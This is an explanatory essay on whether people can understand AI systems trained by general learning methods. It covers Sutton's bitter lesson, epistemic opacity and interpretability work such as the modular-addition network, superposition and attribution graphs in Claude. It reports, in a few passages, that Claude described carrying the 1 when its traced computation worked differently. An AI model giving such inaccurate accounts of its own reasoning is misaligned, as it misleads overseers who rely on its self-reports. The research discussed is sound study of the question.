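# Can humans understand the reasoning of advanced AI systems built by scaling general learning methods?

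## What does it mean to understand an AI system's reasoning?

An AI system reaches its conclusions, whether a chess move, a diagnosis or a mathematical proof, through a very large number of small calculations. In older systems, programmers wrote the rules for these calculations. In the strongest current systems, a general learning method produces the rules, given enough data and computing power, and the developers do not know beforehand what the rules will be and often do not know afterwards. The AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that such general methods beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Whether people can understand how these systems reason depends a good deal on what "reason" and "understand" mean, since both words have several meanings.

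### How a trained network differs from a written program

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which it sends to the next layer. For example, if a neuron receives 3 and 1 and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is 0.5. If the rule is to keep positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, the activation is 0.5. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with each picture or sentence the network receives. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights or more. The model's internal computation is all the calculations that turn its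 input into its output.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Developers give the network an example, such as a sentence missing its next word, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the network's guess was from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is the step size. The process then repeats with the next batch of examples. Pre-training, the first stage, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In an image network, early layers may come to respond to edges and deeper ones to faces, although nobody programmed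 them to do so.

A payroll program may contain a line that multiplies the hourly wage by 1.5 once the week's hours pass 40. A programmer put that line there for a reason, which a colleague can ask about. Engineers write a neural network's training procedure in the same way, and they choose the data, the loss and the number of layers, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network uses. A weight in the network has a value such as 0.0317 because that value, in combination with all the other weights, made the loss smaller.

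*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematical discovery, makes the same distinction. Students in a first machine learning course write their own backpropagation code, so there is nothing mysterious about how training works, but nobody can survey the factors that govern a finished network's behaviour. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds that the finished network is also transparent in a purely mathematical sense, since anyone who has the weights can write out the whole formula and compute every activation. But the formula does not generally come with an interpretation in terms of its subject matter, such as a tumour or a sentence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

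Training may also be harder to understand than the classroom exercise suggests. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of understanding a network's predictions from the difficulty of understanding the learning that produced the network, and argues that the second remains even with full access to the learning mechanism. A person can know the rule for every training step and still not know why training produced this network rather than another.

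AI systems can combine learning from examples with search and reinforcement learning. Search means trying out possibilities and comparing where they lead, as a chess program does when it plays through many continuations before it moves. A network can guide the search by picking out the continuations worth examining. In reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt and receives a reward or a penalty. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the attempt by testing the answer, and the system may then reach the answer by any method that scores well.

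A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes out before it gives an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified this line by line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Much recent progress in AI has come from training models to write out such working and from giving them more computation while they do it.

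### The computation, the written reasoning and the product

"The reasoning of an AI system" can refer to its internal computation, the working it writes down, or the reasoning in its product, if the product contains any. These can differ even for a simple sum. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the answer and another its last digit. Its answer, 95, was correct and easy to check, but when the researchers asked how it got there, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

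In that case the description came after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model processes its own earlier text as it writes. A chain of thought might therefore match how the answer was produced more closely. Researchers call this degree of match "faithfulness". It can't be judged by how sensible the text sounds, since the argument for the sugar cube was also fluent.

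An AI system's products differ in how much of the reasoning they contain. A proof contains its argument, so a mathematician can study it without considering what happened inside the network. A diagnosis such as "malignant" contains no argument, so a doctor who wants the reasons has to look at the system's written working or its internals. A chess move falls between the two, because it explains nothing but a strong player can examine what would follow from it.

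### Checking, following and grasping

Suppose someone multiplies 58 by 37 on paper and gets 2,146. A neighbour who does the same multiplication on a calculator can check that the answer is right without reading any of the working.

Suppose a neighbour reads through a long multiplication of 58 by 37. Seven eights are 56, so write 6 and carry 5. Seven fives are 35, and the carried 5 makes 40, so the top row is 406. The row for the 3 is 174, written one place further to the left, and the two rows add up to 2,146. A person who sees how each step follows from the last by the rules of long multiplication has followed the calculation. But many people who can do this would struggle to explain why the 174 moves to the left.

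The row shifts because the 3 in 37 stands for 30. Everyday Mathematics' *Partial-Products Multiplication Algorithm*, a set of slides from an American school curriculum, makes this explicit by splitting 58 into 50 + 8 and 37 into 30 + 7. This gives four products, 1,500, 350, 240 and 56, which add up to 2,146. Someone who sees why this works understands the method, and can show this by calculating 58 × 37 as 60 × 37 − 2 × 37, explaining the shifted row to a child, or recognising the same pattern in algebra when (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) expands into four terms.

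Teachers have long argued about this gap. In an article for mathematics teachers, Skemp (1976) distinguished "relational" understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why, from "instrumental" understanding, or "rules without reasons". Skemp had not considered the instrumental kind to be understanding until a colleague pointed out that many people use the word that way. Henri Poincaré raised the same doubt about proofs in a passage that the mathematics educator Anna Sierpinska discusses. He asked whether understanding a theorem's proof amounts to checking in turn that each inference is correct.

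Checking reasoning is usually easier than following it, and following it is usually easier than grasping it, but someone who manages a harder one may still fail at an easier one. A person may grasp why long multiplication works and still miss a carrying error. Conversely, a program that verifies formal proofs can give people a very reliable check on an argument that none of them has followed.

### What it is to understand a program

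Research on how programmers read code helps define grasping, which can otherwise sound like a mere feeling of insight that would be hard to verify. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of how programmers understand code, including one by Stanley Letovsky. In Letovsky's model, the programmer builds a mental picture with three layers. The specification holds the program's goals, the implementation holds the data structures and functions in the code, and an annotation layer links each goal to the code that achieves it. When a link is incomplete, the programmer has what Letovsky calls a dangling purpose. While building this picture, programmers form conjectures about what a thing is, how the program achieves a goal, and why a piece of code is there.

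An experiment shows how someone can know what a piece of code does without knowing why. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, filmed six professional programmers as they added a feature to a program of about 300 lines that managed a small database of personnel records. The feature would restore records that the user had deleted. In the existing deletion routine, one line set a variable to zero. According to the documentation, this variable held the position of the current record, or zero if there was none.

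The reason for the line was in a distant part of the program. To save time, the search routine reused the previous record if the user asked for the same name twice in a row, and the zero stopped it from reusing a record the user had just deleted. Four of the six programmers visibly stumbled over the line. One of them traced the data through the code until they found the line's purpose. Another, a more experienced reader, decided that the zero simply marked the record as gone. This was plausible but wrong, and as a result that programmer's version of the program ran unnecessary searches.

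Six people are a small sample, and Letovsky and Soloway acknowledge that transcripts of people thinking aloud are hard to quantify. The example is useful because we can say exactly what this programmer lacked, namely the link between one line and its goal. Understanding in this sense has parts, and an observer can test for each of them, for instance by asking for a modification and seeing whether it works.

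The account has to be adapted for neural networks. Letovsky and Soloway say the aim of reading a program is to recover the intentions behind the code, but there are no intentions behind an individual weight. A researcher studying a network has the whole implementation and knows the overall goal, at least in the form of the loss. To explain how the implementation achieves the goal, the researcher has to ask what a part of the network contributes to the output. Perhaps only some parts make a contribution that a person can describe briefly.

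### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) argued that computation has given science distinctively new methods, which raise new questions about knowledge. The main one concerns epistemic opacity, which arises when people use a process without knowing everything that matters about it. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if that person cannot know them all, "given the nature of" the person.

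Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. Humphreys notes that a step in a proof may be a relevant part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to count for another. The plain version is also very easy to satisfy because the word "all" means that one unknown relevant element is enough, so a pocket calculator is opaque to most people who own one. Humphreys says in a footnote that anyone who wants definitions of partial and full opacity can construct them.

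The examples in the 2009 paper are computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a system such as the weather develops. They run so fast and involve so many operations that no person or group can in practice reproduce them. A complete record would not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", with nothing in it to point out the turbulence or the temperature. A full list of a network's activations is hard to understand for much the same reason.

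The impossibility in essential opacity could be a limit in practice, which more time, better tools or more training could remove, or a limit in principle, which would survive all of them. The term suggests a limit in principle, but *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a paper on explaining AI systems, interprets Humphreys's notion of possibility as practical, tied to a person's limited time, money and computing power. Much in Humphreys's text supports that reading. He dismisses appeals to what people or machines could compute with unlimited time as "a philosophical fantasy". He also grants that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that only a simulation can now handle. That opacity therefore depends on the mathematics of the period as well as on human nature.

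### Too long and too unfamiliar

Reasoning can be hard to follow because it has too many steps or because it relies on an idea the reader doesn't know. Someone who had never heard of multiplication could still confirm the answer to 58 × 37 by adding up thirty-seven 58s, which would be tedious but involve only familiar steps. Someone who knew only Roman numerals would struggle to follow long multiplication written out on paper, even though it takes just a few short rows, because they wouldn't know that the position of a digit means anything.

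Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, connects the two difficulties. Responding to complaints that a batch of proofs from OpenAI's models gave no insight, he returned to his thesis work, in which a program searched other programs for known patterns and replaced each with a short call to a shared library. The rewritten program was meant to be shorter and easier to understand because it consisted of things the reader already knew. He suggests measuring a proof the same way, by its size relative to a library of shared definitions and theorems. A proof that uses terms like "groups" or "modular forms" is short for a reader who knows those concepts. An AI system can make its proof needlessly long by not introducing a definition for an idea it uses repeatedly.

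On this measure, length and unfamiliarity can partly be traded for each other. A new concept shortens the argument but has to be learned, and a reader who refuses to learn it can unpack its definition and accept a longer argument. Letovsky allows for criteria other than size. The trade also requires a definition to unpack, which formal proofs always supply but neural networks do not. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys later extended the idea of opacity to neural networks for a related reason: the computer constructs the internal representations, and people may be unable to interpret them. A psychiatrist who helps design a system for reading brain scans can choose to have it measure the thickness of the cortex, which means something in psychiatry. If the network constructs its own measurements, it is hard to say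 how they came about or whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would recognise.

Ratti thinks Humphreys drew too pessimistic a conclusion from this, because scientists keep control over other parts of the work and because control is a matter of degree. In his view, control grows as a system's behaviour better meets the standards of a field and as scientists can better trace how its results came about. Either can improve without the other, just as someone can check a result without following how it was reached.

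The length of a piece of reasoning seems to be only a practical limit on understanding it, since people can divide up the work, build tools or find a shorter argument. An unfamiliar concept is also only a practical limit as long as somebody can learn it. It would be a limit in principle only if no human being could be taught it, and philosophers disagree about whether such concepts exist.

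## What does Sutton's bitter lesson imply about human understanding?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the two-page essay "The Bitter Lesson" to advise other AI researchers on where to put their effort. He does not discuss whether people can understand the resulting systems. But he describes machines that succeed without built-in human knowledge and calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", so readers can easily take the essay as a prediction that nobody will understand the best AI systems.

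### What Sutton argued in 2019

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually treat the available computing power as fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge of the subject as one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computing power grows so much that a method able to use it overtakes the program with the added knowledge.

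Sutton sees the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their knowledge into a program, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scale up search and learning.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search instead, and these researchers objected that people didn't play that way. Go repeated the pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search, but programs succeeded when they combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is.

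In the 1970s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks instead build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in the image.

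Sutton concludes from these cases that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power there is. He also thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries and building those into machines. He sees these as part of an endlessly complex outside world, and thinks designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. Finally, he objects that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery itself works. So he wants people to understand the process of learning, but this leaves open whether they can also understand what a machine has learned.

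### Sutton's later views

Many people have used the essay to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton has doubts about this. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that language models use massive computation, but that training them on the Internet also puts in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of general methods beating methods that rely on human knowledge. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and it has no goal that would make one action better than another.

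Patel disagreed with much of this and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning about the physical world. The theorems AI systems have proved since then therefore do not settle the disagreement.

Sutton prefers experience mainly because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which he explains in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The hypothesis is that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because the world contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep learning as it meets new parts of the world. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same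 reason, since a small program can generate only a small world.

Sutton has also become more explicit about what the lesson does not claim. He told Sequoia's interviewers that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice people attached to prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

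Sutton comes closest to discussing human understanding in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. They propose agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Most such systems did not yet exist when they wrote. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking and expect these agents to discover more efficient ones. One sentence in their list of risks says that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

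### From the essay to incomprehensible AI

The argument that would take a reader from Sutton's essay to AI that nobody can understand has roughly these steps:

1. The most capable AI systems will come from general learning methods and large amounts of computation, not from built-in human knowledge.
2. Human concepts do not shape what these methods find.
3. What the methods find is as complex as the world it describes.
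4. People can grasp only what is simple or what fits concepts they already have.
5. So people will not grasp how the most capable AI systems reach their conclusions.

This argument is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published all five steps together. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) comes closest. It cites the bitter lesson as the reason models keep growing, argues that people can take in only so much information from an explanation, and concludes that explanation may never catch up with complexity. Other writers supply single steps. A forum post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, uses the bitter lesson to argue that automated optimisation keeps replacing human design. Another, *the limited upside of interpretability*, compares neural networks with ecosystems, whose behaviour is hard to predict because nobody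 can list the relevant factors in advance.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts describes and rejects a more general version of the argument that doesn't rely on Sutton. On this view, quality and interpretability conflict, so either the best models must be uninterpretable or faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow.

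Sutton does not conclude that humans will be unable to understand advanced AI. He told Patel that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and he contrasted AI with children, whom people can have without understanding how their minds work. But he presumably means that researchers will understand the principles of intelligence, not the workings of each trained network.

### Do general methods always win?

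In a set of rough notes, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen tested the lesson against Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. At its peak, Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second on purpose-built chips. But it evaluated them using about 8,000 properties, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is worth more on an open column than on one blocked by a pawn, but Deep Blue gave a blocked rook about half the open-column value if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Its builders said this rule was critically important in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and human knowledge.

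Two decades after Deep Blue, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and played better than any human, which supports Sutton. Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" in the claim that general methods ultimately win. It could mean in five years or in a hundred, so the claim is little help to a researcher choosing a method today. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

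He also points out that computers do many things outside Sutton's list. Progress in factoring large numbers had come far more from human insight into algorithms than from faster machines, and nobody used deep learning to build an operating system. The operating-system example is dated, since language models now write a great deal of software, but they still write ordinary code that a programmer can read.

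Two scientists quoted by Nielsen raise a more serious difficulty. The physicist Kyle Cranmer says that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for standard deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more to subjects where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Sutton's account of vision fits this too, because convolution is human knowledge about images, namely that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture.

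If Rezende is right, the lesson applies more narrowly than Sutton claimed, but this is only limited reassurance that people can understand advanced AI systems. Where people have a good mathematical theory of a subject, they can build it into a network and so know something about how the network works. General learning does best in subjects such as language, where people have no such theory to build in and less to compare the network's methods with.

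*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, criticises the popular version of the lesson, "Scale Is All You Need", arguing that the choice of data and the design of the network also matter. Sutton would accept at least part of this, since he told Sequoia's interviewers that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, provided they improve with more computation. Today's most capable systems do come mostly from learning, and the rest of the argument requires only this.

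### What designers put in and what investigators find

Sutton's advice is about what designers should put into a system. His essay contains no argument about whether human concepts will later develop inside it. A chess program that is never told about king safety may still learn to track it, because a player whose king is in danger tends to lose.

Language models count against the view that human concepts play no part in these systems. They are first trained to predict human text, and picking up the distinctions people make should help a model predict what they write about debt or jealousy. Sutton himself objects that these models contain too much human knowledge.

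The step is more plausible for the systems that Silver and Sutton want. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Later training by trial and error now plays a large part in language models too, so the influence of human concepts may weaken over time. But a network can also arrive at a human idea that nobody showed it, and researchers have worked out one such case in detail.

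### A network that adds by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the kind behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

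The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking". The network had evidently learned a method that nobody had taught it.

To find out, Nanda and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, an attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the parts and steps of its internal computation. They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating around it. For example, in 5 + 4 modulo 7, the ordinary sum is 9, so the answer should be 2.

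Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are about 51.4° apart. The number 5 is then at 257.1° and the number 4 at 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of the point. These are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

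sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Putting in the numbers gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. That point is at 102.9°, two steps around the circle, which is the position of the number 2.

The network still has to pick an answer. It gives every candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between the candidate's position and the point it has just calculated, so a perfect match scores 1. It also repeats the calculation with the numbers spread around the circle in larger steps and adds up the scores. With steps of 51.4° and then of twice that size, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

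| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Steps of 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one step size, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, not far below the right one. With two step sizes, they score 0.40 and the right answer scores 2.00. Using several step sizes matters much more with 113 numbers, because on any single circle the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the idea behind the method is to represent numbers as rotations and combine the rotations, and that the sines and cosines are only the means of doing this.

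The researchers tested this explanation by intervening in the network. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to the five step sizes reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's scores, about 1.4 million in total with one for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer, with a formula made of only five cosine terms. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and made smaller errors on unseen pairs than the network did.

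This meets a demanding standard of understanding, because the researchers could predict what would happen when they changed the network. They could also explain the sudden jump in accuracy during training, which was the end of a gradual process. The circle method grew stronger while the network still relied on memorised answers, and training then removed them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different network, an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

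*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different internal mechanisms for the same task by changing the training settings. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another, even when both give the same answers.

### When the investigators have the wrong concept

Multiplication modulo 113 at first looked much harder to explain. Earlier researchers had analysed trained networks with the method that worked for addition, and found that the networks used all the frequencies instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order.

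Arithmetic modulo 7 again shows why. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the cycle repeats. So 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Because the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. The ordinary product, 20, also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

When Nguyen arranged the numbers by these exponents, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the network's 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency. No neurons did so when the numbers were in their ordinary order. The network had turned multiplication into addition and then used the circle. Nguyen found this mechanism in about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights.

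The multiplication network bears on the claim that people can grasp only what is simple or fits their concepts. The first investigators saw no clear structure in it with the concept they tried, but its workings fitted another human concept. A network may therefore seem incomprehensible because of the tools people use to study it. Investigators might also fail to understand a network for a long time if they need a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

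### Is the result as complex as the world?

Sutton's later view that the world is massively more complex than any agent counts against the claim that a trained system is as complex as the world. If he is right, what an agent knows has to be much simpler than the world. He had already written in 2019 that learning methods must find "good approximations". The argument that people can't understand these systems can still be made with the weaker claim that the approximations are too complex for people.

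Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, says that two equally complex systems could never model each other, which might support this. By the same reasoning, no person could hold a full model of an AI system as complex as a human brain. But people rarely understand anything by holding a full model of it. For example, five cosine terms explain nearly everything the addition network does, even though they are a very incomplete copy of it.

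Sarkar accepts that explanations leave things out and thinks this is the problem. People can absorb only a limited amount from an explanation, so as models grow, explanations have to omit more and become less faithful to the computation behind the answer. The training data is also too large for people to absorb. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

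The calculation is right, but the amount an explanation leaves out is a poor measure of how good it is. Sarkar gives a counterexample in the same paper. The standard equations for fluid flow ignore individual molecules, yet engineers use them to explain a great deal about how water and air move. An explanation can leave out details as long as it still accounts for the behaviour that someone wants to explain. This is usually possible for a fluid, but counting the weights in a large neural network can't settle whether it is possible there.

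Sarkar is also less pessimistic than the paper's title suggests. People explain their actions to one another without knowing anything about their own neurons, and a child who says he took his brother's dessert because his brother stole his sausage has given a satisfactory explanation. Explanations can therefore be useful without describing the internal computation, although they may also be wrong about that computation, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was.

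### From a tiny network to a large one

An obvious objection to the addition example is that the network was tiny and did only one task. Going by its published dimensions, it had fewer than 250,000 weights, while a large language model has billions or more. The researchers also knew the right answer for every possible input, and the mathematics they needed was already in textbooks. There is no complete list of inputs for a model that answers questions about law or medicine, and there may be no short formula to find.

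This reply seems correct. The addition network is a counterexample to the claim that general learning methods always produce something people can't understand, since nobody built trigonometry into it and people now understand it very well. But it is weak evidence about how much of a large model people could explain.

Studies of whether larger networks are harder to understand have had mixed results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports an experiment on nine image networks, with more than 130,000 responses from people who tried to make sense of 767 individual units. It found no effect of network size or training set size on how easy the units were to interpret, so it does not support a steady decline with size. However, the newest designs appeared to be harder to interpret than older ones.

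*You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that larger models could even become easier to interpret, because extra capacity may allow them to learn simpler structures that many models share. This is a conjecture, and the paper also acknowledges that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

Some people think that neural networks are a fairly favourable case for human understanding. Potts observes that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built themselves. The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* compares them with other possible routes to general intelligence, such as artificial neurons in a physical device, where just reading the strength of a connection could take a huge amount of work. In a digital network, investigators can read every weight and repeat an experiment as often as they like, although access to the weights was never the main difficulty.

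Biology already has AI models that are useful but hard to learn from. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often cannot understand the patterns it finds and so gain no biological insight from them. He thinks interpretability research can help, and cites recent papers in which it has begun to.

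## How much of a large model's internal computation can researchers explain?

Researchers can explain nearly all of the tiny network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle. They can explain much less of a commercial language model. They can often tell what a piece of the model's internal activity represents, and for some questions they can trace the main steps to the answer, but nobody can fully explain how such a model produces even one ordinary reply.

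### Why single neurons were hard to read

The simplest way to study a network is to examine one neuron at a time. Researchers collect the inputs that make a neuron most active and look for what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but others respond to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

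The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. There would then be too few neurons for each concept to have its own, so the network would represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across several neurons.

Three concepts can share two neurons in this way. For example, the pattern for dogs could be (1, 0), the pattern for debt (−0.5, 0.87) and the pattern for Denmark (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these point 120° apart. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activity by the concept's pattern, number by number, and adding the results. A sentence about dogs alone produces the activity (1, 0), which scores 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others. If negative scores count as zero, only dogs remain. But an investigator who looked only at the first neuron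 would see −0.5 for both debt and Denmark, and would wonder what they have in common.

The scheme works less well when concepts occur together. A sentence about dogs and debt produces (0.5, 0.87), which scores only 0.5 for each. A sentence about all three concepts produces (0, 0), so none of them can be detected. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Language meets this condition, since very few sentences mention dogs, debt or Denmark.

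### Extracting features

If concepts are directions, investigators have to find the directions. Sparse dictionary learning does this by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. The second network keeps a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and tries to rebuild each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

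Here *x* is the activity, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using a lot of the dictionary at once, and λ sets how heavily. In the example above, if each direction in the dictionary involved only one neuron, rebuilding the pattern for debt would take two directions: (−1, 0) at a strength of 0.5 and (0, 1) at a strength of 0.87, a total of 1.37. A dictionary that contained the arrow for debt would need only that arrow, at a strength of 1, so training favours including it.

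Researchers use the term "features" for the directions this process produces. Nobody tells the second network to look for cities or grammatical roles. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released the year before. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to predict the neurons' outputs from their inputs, rather than to copy the model's activity. Replacing the neurons with this dictionary gives what they call a replacement model, which behaves roughly like the original but has parts that people can label.

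### Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin

The researchers gave Claude the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

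The researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on the way to the answer. They ran the sentence through the replacement model and recorded which features were active. Where the replacement model's activity differed from the original's, they added the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret but which shows how much is missing. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered later ones, removed everything with little effect on the answer, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

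In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas features and this second group together led to "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed that group instead, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

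The last of these results is hard to explain unless something in the model plays the role of the state in question. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the model is weaker evidence, because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees that certain effects in the earlier layers will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

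The same kind of tracing showed that Claude doesn't add 36 and 59 by the school method given in its explanation. The graph is useful there because it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and there is no agreed test for satisfying insight. They add that the published examples are successes, that these are biased towards what their tools can detect, and that even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

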